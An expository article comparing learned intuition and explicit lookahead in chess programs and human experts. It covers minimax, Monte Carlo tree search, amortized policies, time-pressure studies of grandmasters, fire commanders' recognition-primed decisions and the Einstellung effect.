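# Learned Intuition and Explicit Lookahead in New Situations

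## What are learned intuition and explicit lookahead, and what makes a situation new?

Learned intuition and explicit lookahead are two ways of choosing what to do. A player using learned intuition recognizes a situation and acts on past training, with little or no computation about the future at the moment of choice. A player using explicit lookahead generates situations that could follow, evaluates them, and chooses by the result. Chess masters and most game-playing programs do both, which is one reason researchers have so often compared the two methods on board games.

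For decades the strength of chess programs came mainly from lookahead. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces their standard design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, one function searches through possible moves and replies, and another scores the positions they lead to. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked the same way. Neural networks have since become so good at judging positions that some play strong chess without any search. It is an open question how far this learned judgment can replace lookahead, especially in situations unlike those in training.

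### Policies and value functions

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. Choosing by policy means taking the action with the highest π(a | s), the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. A value function estimates how good a situation is, V(s), or how good an action is in that situation, Q(s, a). In a game, the natural unit of value is the chance of winning.

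In current programs both usually come from a neural network. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, goes through a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same amount of computation in a clearly drawn endgame as in a complicated middlegame. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose single network outputs a probability for each move and a number for the expected result of the game. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the move probabilities as weights given at a "first glance" of the board.

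A network has far fewer weights than there are possible states, as Plaat points out, so it cannot store a separate answer for each one. Training therefore has to generalize, and an unseen state gets a value that is only "hopefully appropriate".

Explicit lookahead, or search, needs a model in addition to a policy and a value function. A model is a way to work out which situation follows from each action. In board games, the rules provide one.

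### A two-ply example

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. A ply is one move by one player, so this tree is two plies deep. Every value in the table is White's chance of winning.

| Move | Policy probability | Value at a glance | Value after reply 1 | Value after reply 2 | Backed-up value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wins a pawn) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
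| B | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The policy picks A, and so does the value function if White applies it to the three positions immediately after the move. But the pawn was bait, and Black's second reply to A traps White's queen.

Minimax is the classical rule for finding this out. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. The value of a move is therefore the minimum over the replies, and the player takes the move with the largest minimum:

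choose the a that maximizes min over b of V(s after a and b).

The minimum is 0.10 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C, so White plays B. In a deeper tree the same step repeats, alternating between minimum and maximum, and the values passed from the last positions back up to the first are called "backed-up values."

The search still relies on judgment here, because a value function, V, scores the positions at the end of the tree. Lookahead only applies V two plies later, when the queen is already lost and the position is easy to evaluate. If V is wrong there, minimax will return a wrong answer too.

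The number of positions grows quickly with each extra move of lookahead. With roughly 30 legal moves at each turn, looking two plies ahead produces 900 positions, and four plies produces 810,000. Classical engines use alpha-beta pruning to cut branches that provably cannot affect the choice, along with many other shortcuts. According to Plaat, the underlying idea is still to look as far ahead as possible and try every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack.

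### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, gives up on trying everything. It grows the tree selectively, and in AlphaZero and its successors the network decides where the tree grows first. One decision goes like this:

1. Start at the current position and move down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest sum of Q, its average result so far, and U, a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits.
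2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Pass the resulting value back up the path, switching sides at each ply, and update the averages and visit counts.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then play the move with the most visits.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small engine of this type and gives the bonus as U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). P(s, a) is the policy probability, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts visits to the move, and c is 1.5 during training.

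To apply the rule by hand to the tree above, assume that unvisited moves start with an average of 0.4 and that the policy gives Black's two replies equal probability. The first traversal goes to A and returns 0.80. The second goes through A to the harmless reply and returns 0.90. The third goes through A to the other reply, which traps the queen, and returns 0.10. The average for A has dropped to 0.60 and its bonus has shrunk, so A scores 0.99 against 1.18 for B, and the fourth traversal goes to B. From then on, the search mostly chooses the queen-trapping reply for Black, so the average for A falls towards 0.10 and most visits go to B.

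If the policy had given that reply a probability near zero, the search would have taken much longer to try it. MCTS corrects the network's initial estimates but also depends on them. This dependence lets it examine fewer positions. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for the classical engine Stockfish, and still won their match.

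### From one pass to a full tree

There is no sharp line between playing by intuition and playing by search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to reproduce Stockfish's judgments and compared several ways of using them to choose a move. The method that takes the least computation uses one forward pass, in which the network outputs a probability for every move, and the program plays the most probable one. Another gives the network the position together with each legal move in turn, and the network estimates the chance of winning, which takes about 30 passes.

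Another method plays out each legal move on an internal board and picks the resulting position that is worst for the opponent. This takes about as many passes, but the program now constructs future positions, so strictly speaking it looks one ply ahead. Ruoss and colleagues still count it as play without explicit search. This is sensible because no tree grows beyond the first move, and the method would still fall into the trap in the example above. Other methods look further ahead by building trees of a hundred positions, a thousand, or many more.

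Comparing the strength of these players calls for a common scale. The usual one is the Elo rating, which converts a rating difference into an expected score. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. For a player rated 200 points higher, the formula gives an expected score of about 0.76 per game, which could mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in 100 games. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, as *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) explains.

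On this scale, Braun's engine rated 1,658 when it simply played the move its policy ranked first. With the same network, it rated 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. The first hundred searches added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. The lower ratings are rough, because matches against two different opponents at 100 searches gave estimates 128 points apart.

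Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would change no prediction, and the same rating can mean different strengths in different pools. The chess site Lichess, which uses a refinement of Elo called Glicko-2, explains in *Chess rating systems* that ratings compare players only within one pool. The strongest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,895 on Lichess against humans and 2,299 against other programs. One possible reason for the gap is that the pools are separate. Humans also tend to resign lost games that programs would keep playing, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more harshly.

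Even within one pool, the same rating can reflect different levels of skill in different years, because ratings don't show improvement that all players share. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million tournament games from before and after neural-network engines became freely available in 2020. Draws, which are more common among stronger players, rose by about four percentage points, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. They estimated that players rated 2000 afterwards drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before.

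### Amortization

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, considers a family of related problems in which the task is to find, for each situation x, the answer y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). An ordinary solver starts from scratch on each problem. An amortized method spreads the work across problems by training a model to predict the solution from x, with a small average error over the situations that occur in training. The trained model's prediction then serves as the answer. In one of Amos's examples, which uses a model of images, predicting the solutions to a batch of problems took 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same batch from scratch took 8 seconds.

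In chess, x is the position and y is the move. In a machine, "learned intuition" means an amortized policy, where the computation happens in training and the player reuses its results at the board. Training can take a lot of computation. To train their networks, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion combinations of position and move at 50 milliseconds each, the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. This is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger system. Nobody programmed a search procedure into the finished network, but it learned from the results of a great deal of search. *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) distinguishes two uses of lookahead with terms from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. Background planning improves a policy or value estimates, and decision-time planning picks the action for the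 current situation.

Many systems combine learned intuition with explicit lookahead. AlphaZero trains its policy to favor the moves its searches visited most, and the improved policy then guides better searches. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) likens this cycle to the way human players learn, with slow study improving intuition and intuition directing the study. The method in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) stores the values found by earlier searches in a network, so that later searches work well with very little computation. Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which don't use the cost function after training, from semi-amortized models, which keep using it, typically over several rounds. A network that chooses a move in one pass is fully amortized, while AlphaZero is closer to semi-amortized because it also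 searches during play.

### Four grades of novelty

Training fits an amortized policy to the situations in its data, in proportion to how often each occurs. A situation can be "new" to the policy in at least four senses.

In the mildest form of novelty, the exact situation was not in the training data but could easily have been. Chess positions are almost always new in this sense, because the number of possible positions grows so quickly after the opening. Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions from 10 million online games and tested on 1,000 games from the following month. Only 14.7% of the test positions had appeared in training, mostly ones from the first few moves, as had 1.33% of the positions in a separate set of puzzles. Any network that plays decent chess must therefore handle this kind of novelty, since it could not rely on memory alone beyond the first few moves.

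A rare or shifted situation follows the same rules as familiar ones, but the training data contained few or no examples like it. Such situations are called out-of-distribution. Examples include endgames with three knights on one side and the early positions of Chess960, in which the pieces move as usual but the back rank starts in one of 960 arrangements. Rarity is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between these situations and familiar ones. Writers on planning usually have this grade of newness in mind when they recommend lookahead. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their environment, says that search at decision time lets an agent adapt to out-of-distribution states. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on controlling moving systems, describes a one-pass policy that imitates a planner but cannot recover from states outside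 the planner's usual range, and adds a check that hands such states back to the planner.

When the rules or the goal change, the right move can change even if the board looks ordinary. For example, chess without castling has different rules, and a game won by the first player to lose every piece has a different goal. A search program given the new rules will generate legal continuations, but its value function may still reflect the old game.

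Finally, a situation may be new because an opponent chose it to exploit the player, even if the position is of a familiar kind. A policy may err in about one in a hundred positions drawn at random, but an opponent who has learned where the errors are can aim for one in every game.

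## How much of human expertise is intuition and how much is calculation?

Strong chess players can often pick a good move within seconds, and they can also calculate long lines of play. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over which of these abilities makes them strong. Some explain chess skill mainly by recognition, arguing that years of practice fill a player's memory with patterns that bring good moves to mind. Others give a large share to calculation, the human form of explicit lookahead. Almost everyone accepts that experts do both. The disagreement over how much each contributes has lasted partly because the two camps have often drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

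### The recognition account

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot started the debate in 1946 with a study of chess players who thought aloud while choosing a move. Gobet sums up the findings in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. World-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but they found the good ones much earlier. In de Groot's judgment, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Skilled players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look.

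William Chase and Herbert Simon explained these observations in 1973 by proposing that a player stores familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that recognizing a chunk brings an associated move to mind. Simulations from the same year suggested that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Such a memory acts as a policy because it maps the pieces on the board to moves worth considering.

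Gobet and Simon (1998) point out in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that Chase and Simon meant recognition to be part of search, not a replacement for it. When a master imagines a move, the resulting position contains chunks that suggest the next move. This resembles Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network.

Chase and Simon originally thought that chunks held six or seven pieces at most, which seems too few to represent the plans that masters talk about. That limit came partly from their experiment, in which players rebuilt positions by hand and could grasp only so many pieces at once. When Gobet and Simon repeated it on a computer screen, they found chunks averaging up to seventeen pieces among masters and grandmasters. They revised the theory to include templates, which are large patterns with open slots for the details that vary. Gobet also built a computer model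 of search based on this theory. With 150,000 chunks, roughly grandmaster level, 62% of the moves it generated while looking ahead came from templates, 23% from smaller chunks, and 15% from general rules of thumb.

The idea has spread beyond chess. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) discusses the psychologist Gary Klein's "recognition-primed decision" model, which holds that the first option experienced people consider is usually workable. Trainers in nursing, sports and the military now drill typical situations so that the right response comes quickly. If experts calculate more than this model implies, that training leaves out part of their skill.

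### The case for calculation

Dennis Holding, the main early critic, argued in 1985 that chess skill rests on search, evaluation and general knowledge. He and Reynolds tested players on random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. After seeing these positions for a few seconds, stronger players remembered them no better than weaker players did, but they searched more effectively for the best move. Their advantage therefore seemed not to depend on recognition. Gobet and Simon replied that players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine later, so a memory test on the position they were shown cannot rule out a role for recognition.

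The reply is fair, but if every good move deep in a calculation can count as recognition, it will be hard to tell the two theories apart with experiments on move choice. Holding's theory was weak in a different way, because he never explained how a master decides which few lines to search and gave no testable rates of search or learning.

Researchers have also disagreed about how much masters search. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) concluded that earlier work had "vastly underestimated" what experts can do. When they gave players complex positions, the stronger players searched deeper, faster and through more positions. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in previous studies. The result is more persuasive because Gobet was by then a leading defender of the recognition account.

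*Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli) repeated de Groot's procedure about 70 years later with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than lower-rated players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in the older studies, but the overall pattern still supported de Groot. These results are consistent if players search as much as the position requires. A grandmaster may need very little search to find a good move in an ordinary position, so the number of moves considered there is a poor measure of how much the grandmaster could search in a harder one.

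### Differences between players and the value of time

Much of the debate confuses the question of what explains the differences between players with the question of whether more time improves a given player's moves. Suppose three players have ratings of 2700, 2500 and 2300 in slow chess, and each plays the equivalent of 300 points worse in fast chess. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, so fast results would predict slow results perfectly. A psychologist might then conclude that calculation hardly matters, even though all three would be playing much worse moves. This decline wouldn't show in the results of a fast tournament, because they would all get worse by the same amount.

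Players can also differ mainly in calculation yet gain little from extra minutes, if the good calculators do most of their work in the first few seconds. So we can't infer how much players gain from extra time from how much they differ in calculation, or the reverse. How far intuition can replace lookahead depends mostly on the value of time, meaning how much a given player loses when there is no chance to calculate.

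### What separates stronger from weaker players

In blitz chess, each player has about five minutes for the whole game. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that this leaves little time for search, so blitz results should closely match players' ratings if fast processes explain most differences in skill. In three samples of blitz tournaments, the two did match closely. Players' blitz ranks accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variance in their rating ranks (correlations of 0.80 to 0.90), even though they had less than 5% of the normal time.

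This correlation is good evidence that whatever makes a player strong in slow games mostly works in fast ones too. It is weaker evidence that recognition is responsible, because strong players also calculate in blitz, and someone who calculates quickly and accurately could do well at both speeds. Chang and Lane (2016) found that blitz players, especially the stronger ones, spent a long time on selected moves, sometimes more than a minute and a half. Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues from players' own reports and two small studies that even games with one minute per player involve conscious deliberation.

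Burns also predicted that, if search contributes to skill, restricting it should narrow the gaps between players, though less so at higher levels. This prediction gets less attention, but the tournament results matched it, so some of the better player's advantage in slow chess seems to come from search.

A more direct way to measure intuition is to remove the position after a few seconds. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed players each position for five seconds, then asked who stood better, on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Unlike choosing a move, which tests something like a policy, this task tests something like a value function. The 63 players ranged from candidate masters to the world elite, and included eight of the 39 people in the world then rated 2700 or more.

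Stronger players gave more accurate evaluations. Measured against a chess program's evaluation, the average error was 1.58 steps for candidate masters, 1.52 for masters, 1.39 for international players and 1.17 for the world-class group. Rating accounted for 44% of the variance in error. The stronger players did not take longer to answer, so their greater accuracy did not come from spending more time.

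The 56 positions were spread evenly over the seven steps, so a player who answered "equal" every time would have had an average error of 12/7, or about 1.71. Candidate masters did only slightly better than this, and even world-class players missed by more than a step on average. Some of the error may come from the scale, because a "clear" advantage is hard to distinguish from a "decisive" one. Still, five seconds seems to be long enough for differences between strong and weaker experts to show, but too short for even the strongest to evaluate a position reliably.

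The experiment also bears on a more radical version of the recognition account, held by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They argued that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without first identifying its parts, and rarely deliberate over ordinary tasks. If so, the complexity of a position should not affect players' accuracy, but the average error was 1.31 in positions with about 16 pieces and 1.50 in positions with about 25. Chassy and colleagues conclude that players very quickly build up the overall impression from smaller patterns. They think that players interleave recognition and search almost all the time, and do not take their results to show that search is unimportant.

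### What a player loses with less time

An early experiment offers only weak evidence that chess masters play almost as well when they have less time. In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three masters with three much weaker players, in blitz and in slower games. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz, while the masters' moves did not. But the judges who scored the moves could not tell the two groups apart in the slower games, although the players' chess ratings implied that the masters should win nearly every time. A measure that misses such a large difference in skill could easily miss the effect of time pressure on the masters.

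The most disputed case is Garry Kasparov's. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) examined exhibitions in which Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once. He had little time for each move, yet his results corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with 2750 in ordinary tournaments. Gobet and Simon considered this a slight drop, and argued that if a player can lose most of his thinking time and remain a leading grandmaster, his skill must come mostly from recognition.

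Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, considered the same drop large, pointing out that it would have moved Kasparov from first place in the world to about 60th. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 104 points higher has an expected score of about 65%, so Kasparov at his tournament strength would have been a clear favorite against Kasparov at his exhibition strength. Gobet later added four more matches, which raised the median to 2682, but the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points, so the estimate is rough.

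Chabris and Hearst (2003) looked for stronger evidence by counting blunders in games between top grandmasters. They used a program to flag moves that were at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. It found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds a move. They called the difference substantial. Gobet replied that blunders had risen by only 36.5% after a more than sixfold cut in thinking time, and that a player who depended on search should have shown a larger increase.

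Evidence from chess programs weakens this reply. Braun's engine owed much of its strength to search, but cutting its largest search budget tenfold removed only a small part of that gain. A player can therefore depend heavily on search and still lose little from a large cut, as long as enough search remains. Rapid games and simultaneous exhibitions don't show how a grandmaster plays without search.

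Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position and had them think aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with the final choice. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836. Final moves were better than first moves in both groups, especially in difficult positions.

| Positions | Stronger players who kept their first move | Weaker players who kept their first move |
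|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 50% |
| Difficult | 22% | 25% |

In easy positions, the stronger players usually stuck with the first move they mentioned. In difficult positions, they dropped it about as often as the weaker players did, which suggests that they still needed to check it despite their skill.

Chassy and colleagues object that this experiment did not test intuition. Players who think aloud typically spend two or three minutes studying the position before they propose a move, so the "first move" is hardly a first impression. That is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of intuition. But if those minutes had already improved the first move, the experiment would understate the total benefit of thinking.

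Tactical positions may also favor calculation, because a single overlooked reply can decide them. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, where the issues are longer-term. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions, especially under time pressure.

### Grandmasters at two speeds

Vidulich and Tsang compared how the same chess grandmasters played at very different speeds. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament at Wijk aan Zee had a blitz event alongside the main one. Twenty players took part in both, with ratings from 2540 to 2812, and eight of them ranked in the world's top ten. Players had about 3 minutes per move in the main event and 7.5 seconds in the blitz. Vidulich and Tsang matched each slow game with a blitz game between the same two players, which gave them 104 pairs of games.

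They then had a chess program compare each move with the best one available. Their measure, expected blunder per move, is the average value, in pawns, that a player gave away per move. Because it counts even small inaccuracies, it addresses one of Gobet's complaints about Chabris and Hearst, that top-level games are more often lost through an accumulation of small errors than through gross mistakes.

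| | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

At blitz speed, the expected blunder per move nearly doubled, and it rose for 18 of the 20 players. Errors became more frequent, and their size increased even more. The grandmasters as a group played blitz about as inaccurately as the losers of the slow games, who lost 0.39 pawns per move through errors. The winners of the slow games lost 0.15.

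Recognition can partly explain why players choose worse moves with less time. In Gobet's model, a hurried player recognizes fewer patterns. But by the recognition theorists' own account, first impressions form within seconds, so players must spend most of the remaining three minutes examining possible continuations. Recognition may guide every step of that examination, but it is still explicit lookahead, and the grandmasters played much worse when they had less time for it.

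### Fast moves in world championship games

Players in a blitz tournament have to hurry every move. In slow games, they can decide where to save time, at least until the clock runs low. Vidulich and Tsang used this freedom in another study, which covered 11 world championship matches and seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves, and published records gave the time used to about the nearest minute.

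After the opening, the champions slowed to more than six minutes a move on average, then sped up to less than two minutes for moves 36 to 40. Accuracy fell steadily from move 21 to move 40. At move 41, when the players received more time, they slowed down and made far fewer errors. The positions alone can't easily explain this sudden improvement, since the players were continuing the same games.

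Vidulich and Tsang then looked separately at the moves that took less than a minute. For most of the game, these fast moves were more accurate than the slow ones. This may not be evidence for intuition, because the players chose when to move fast, presumably when the right move was clear. From moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, the fast moves were less accurate than the slow ones. Fast moves also worsened the player's position much more when five minutes or less remained before the deadline than when more time remained.

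The champions' quick moves were reliable mainly when they could have taken longer and saw no need to. In a related finding, Russek et al. (2025) report that players think longer where computation is more beneficial. The champions' judgment about when to stop thinking was imperfect, however. Their fast moves contained errors less often than their slow moves, but those errors were larger, averaging more than a pawn. They made many small errors when they thought longest, probably because they saved their longest thinking for the hardest positions.

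These records are an imperfect measure of intuition, because players can calculate within a minute and also think during their opponent's turn. A reply that seems instant may follow ten minutes of calculation. If so, the accuracy of fast moves played without time pressure makes intuition look better than it is.

### Measuring how far ahead people plan

Chess is so complicated that researchers have had to infer search from timing or from what players say. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are easy to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room to plan.

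The researchers inferred how far players looked ahead from their moves instead of asking them. They built a computer model of a player and adjusted it to reproduce each person's moves as closely as possible. The model scores a board by adding up weighted features, then explores the most promising continuations and discards those that look poor. It makes human-like mistakes because its scores contain random noise and it sometimes omits a feature. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the tree of continuations it builds, counting both players' moves.

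The fitted model predicted about 41% of moves it had not seen, far above chance. It also predicted, more loosely, how long people would think. The squares it searched resembled the ones players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. These checks matter because the depth estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their strength rose by about 90 Elo points between the first session and the last, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Players became slightly worse at weighing the features. Overlooking fewer features is arguably a kind of recognition, so recognition and lookahead contributed fairly similar amounts to the improvement. Planning depth also grew with experience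 among 1,000 users of a mobile version. These users started out worse at weighing the features, and they improved at that too.

The finding that search depth increases with expertise is more reliable than the depth estimates themselves. The model's estimates were four to six moves, more than players reported or earlier studies had found. The model often keeps searching after its decision is settled, which people tend not to do. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell, but the increase with expertise remained. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* has since used a close relative of the model, set to a depth of about five, to represent expert play.

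More time improved play in chess but not in this game. In a separate experiment with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, people planned deeper when they had more time but did not play better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more features of the board when they had 20 seconds, which canceled the benefit of planning deeper.

In a memory experiment, more expert players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that better recognition lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and therefore plan further ahead. If so, practice improves calculation partly by improving recognition, and any division of a player's skill between the two is somewhat arbitrary.

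It is less clear how far the result carries over to chess. The commentary *Searching for answers* (2023) called the study an important contribution but described its game as relatively simple. The game's useful features are few and easy to spot, so most adults start with roughly the right idea of what matters. Chess and Go have many features that people learn only through long experience or teaching, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of these features to explain more of an expert's advantage in those games.

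## What do people do when their experience does not fit?

The chess players in the studies so far mostly faced kinds of positions they had known for years. When a situation falls outside their experience, people may recall nothing relevant, or something that fits badly. They do look ahead then, though usually not far. The evidence comes from fire commanders, chess players given misleading or unfamiliar problems, and people playing a game for the first time.

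### Recognition with a mental check

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model came from interviews with fire commanders. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked 26 officers with an average of 23 years of experience about demanding incidents. The researchers identified 156 points in these accounts where an officer could have acted in more than one way. The officers rarely felt that they had chosen anything, though the researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices. The officers compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points.

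According to the model, a decision goes like this:

1. The commander recognizes the scene as a familiar type, from cues such as the color of the smoke and from knowledge of how fires develop.
2. That type brings to mind some expectations and a queue of actions, with the most typical action first.
3. If the situation is unusual and there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place.
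4. If the action works in imagination, the commander goes ahead. If it almost works, the commander modifies it, and if it fails, the next action in the queue gets the same treatment.

When events violate the commander's expectations, the commander reassesses the situation. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect did not fit the usual pattern.

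In game-program terms, recognition is a policy, and imagining the action is explicit lookahead along a single line. The method always gives the commander something to do, which matters while a fire is growing, but it stops at the first action that seems good enough.

One rescue shows both the strength and the limits of the mental check. A semiconscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign at a highway overpass while two firefighters held her arms and legs. Their commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. She was face down, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger everyone and that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A standard strap had the same drawbacks, and he could not find a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind.

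All this took him less than a minute. But ladder belts are made for sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. By imagining the rescue, he had ruled out some bad ideas, but he had missed a flaw in the one he used and had not thought of the better one.

A fire at an oil pumping station took almost a week to contain. No one involved, including the local firefighters, had ever dealt with anything like it.

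| How the officers reached the decision | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Officers made 87% of their decisions by recognition in the other incidents, but 45% at the pumping station. Novelty may not be the only reason for the difference, because the officers at the pumping station had more time and usually decided in groups. Nine of the 22 decisions there took more than five minutes, while no decision in the other incidents did. The study also relied on the officers' memories and did not measure how good their decisions were.

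### When intuition deserves trust

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

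Burning buildings and sick infants give early signs of what will happen, so commanders and nurses can learn to read them. Stock prices are different, because any useful public sign would already have changed the price. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

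Both conditions apply to particular tasks, not to a person's expertise as a whole. A commander who has fought hundreds of house fires has had no chance to learn how a skyscraper burns when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged. The theory predicts that the commander's intuition will be unreliable in such a fire, even though the commander is an expert and fires follow regular laws.

A commander whose experience does not fit the situation may still have an intuition, and it may feel just as convincing as a sound one, because people cannot tell by introspection where their intuitions come from. Kahneman and Klein therefore reject confidence as a guide to whether an intuition is sound. But they think experts can often notice when a situation is abnormal, as the officer in the burning house did. Klein puts more weight on this ability, and Kahneman puts more on cases where professionals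 go beyond their competence without noticing.

An expert has a reason to slow down and think when a new situation looks strange, but gets no such warning when it looks familiar yet calls for an unusual response. A familiar-looking position can mislead even a chess master, although Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge.

### When a familiar idea blocks a better one

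Psychologists call this kind of failure the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After practicing one method on five puzzles, more than 80% of participants kept using it when a shorter method became available. When only the shorter method would work, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles.

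Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether real expertise has the same effect. They gave 34 strong chess players a position with two forced wins and unlimited time to find the shorter one. The longer win was a smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every serious player knows. The shorter one took three moves and was less familiar. Players who missed it then saw the position again with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter win intact. Another 24 players, all weaker, saw only this second version.

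| Players | Average rating | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

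When the familiar win was on the board, the international masters, masters and candidate masters did about as well as players rated 600 points lower did when it was absent. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent is expected to score about 3% against them. The estimate is rough because each group had only six to eleven players, but the effect was clearly large. It also surprised other experts, twelve of whom saw both solutions and guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

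Missing the shorter mate arguably makes no difference, since both lines win. In another experiment, with 36 new players, the familiar move led to a clear advantage, but the less familiar one led to a greater advantage. Across four such positions, 92% of grandmasters and international masters found the best move, compared with 69% of masters and 35% of candidate masters. The effect was again about 600 points. All of these players found the best move in an easier fifth position.

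The strongest players in this experiment more often saw the best move at once, and they also recovered more often when their first idea was poorer. In the three positions where anyone saw the best move immediately, the strongest group recovered in 11 of the 12 cases where they had not, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters. Players with greater expertise were therefore more flexible, even though less expert players' knowledge often kept them from finding a better move.

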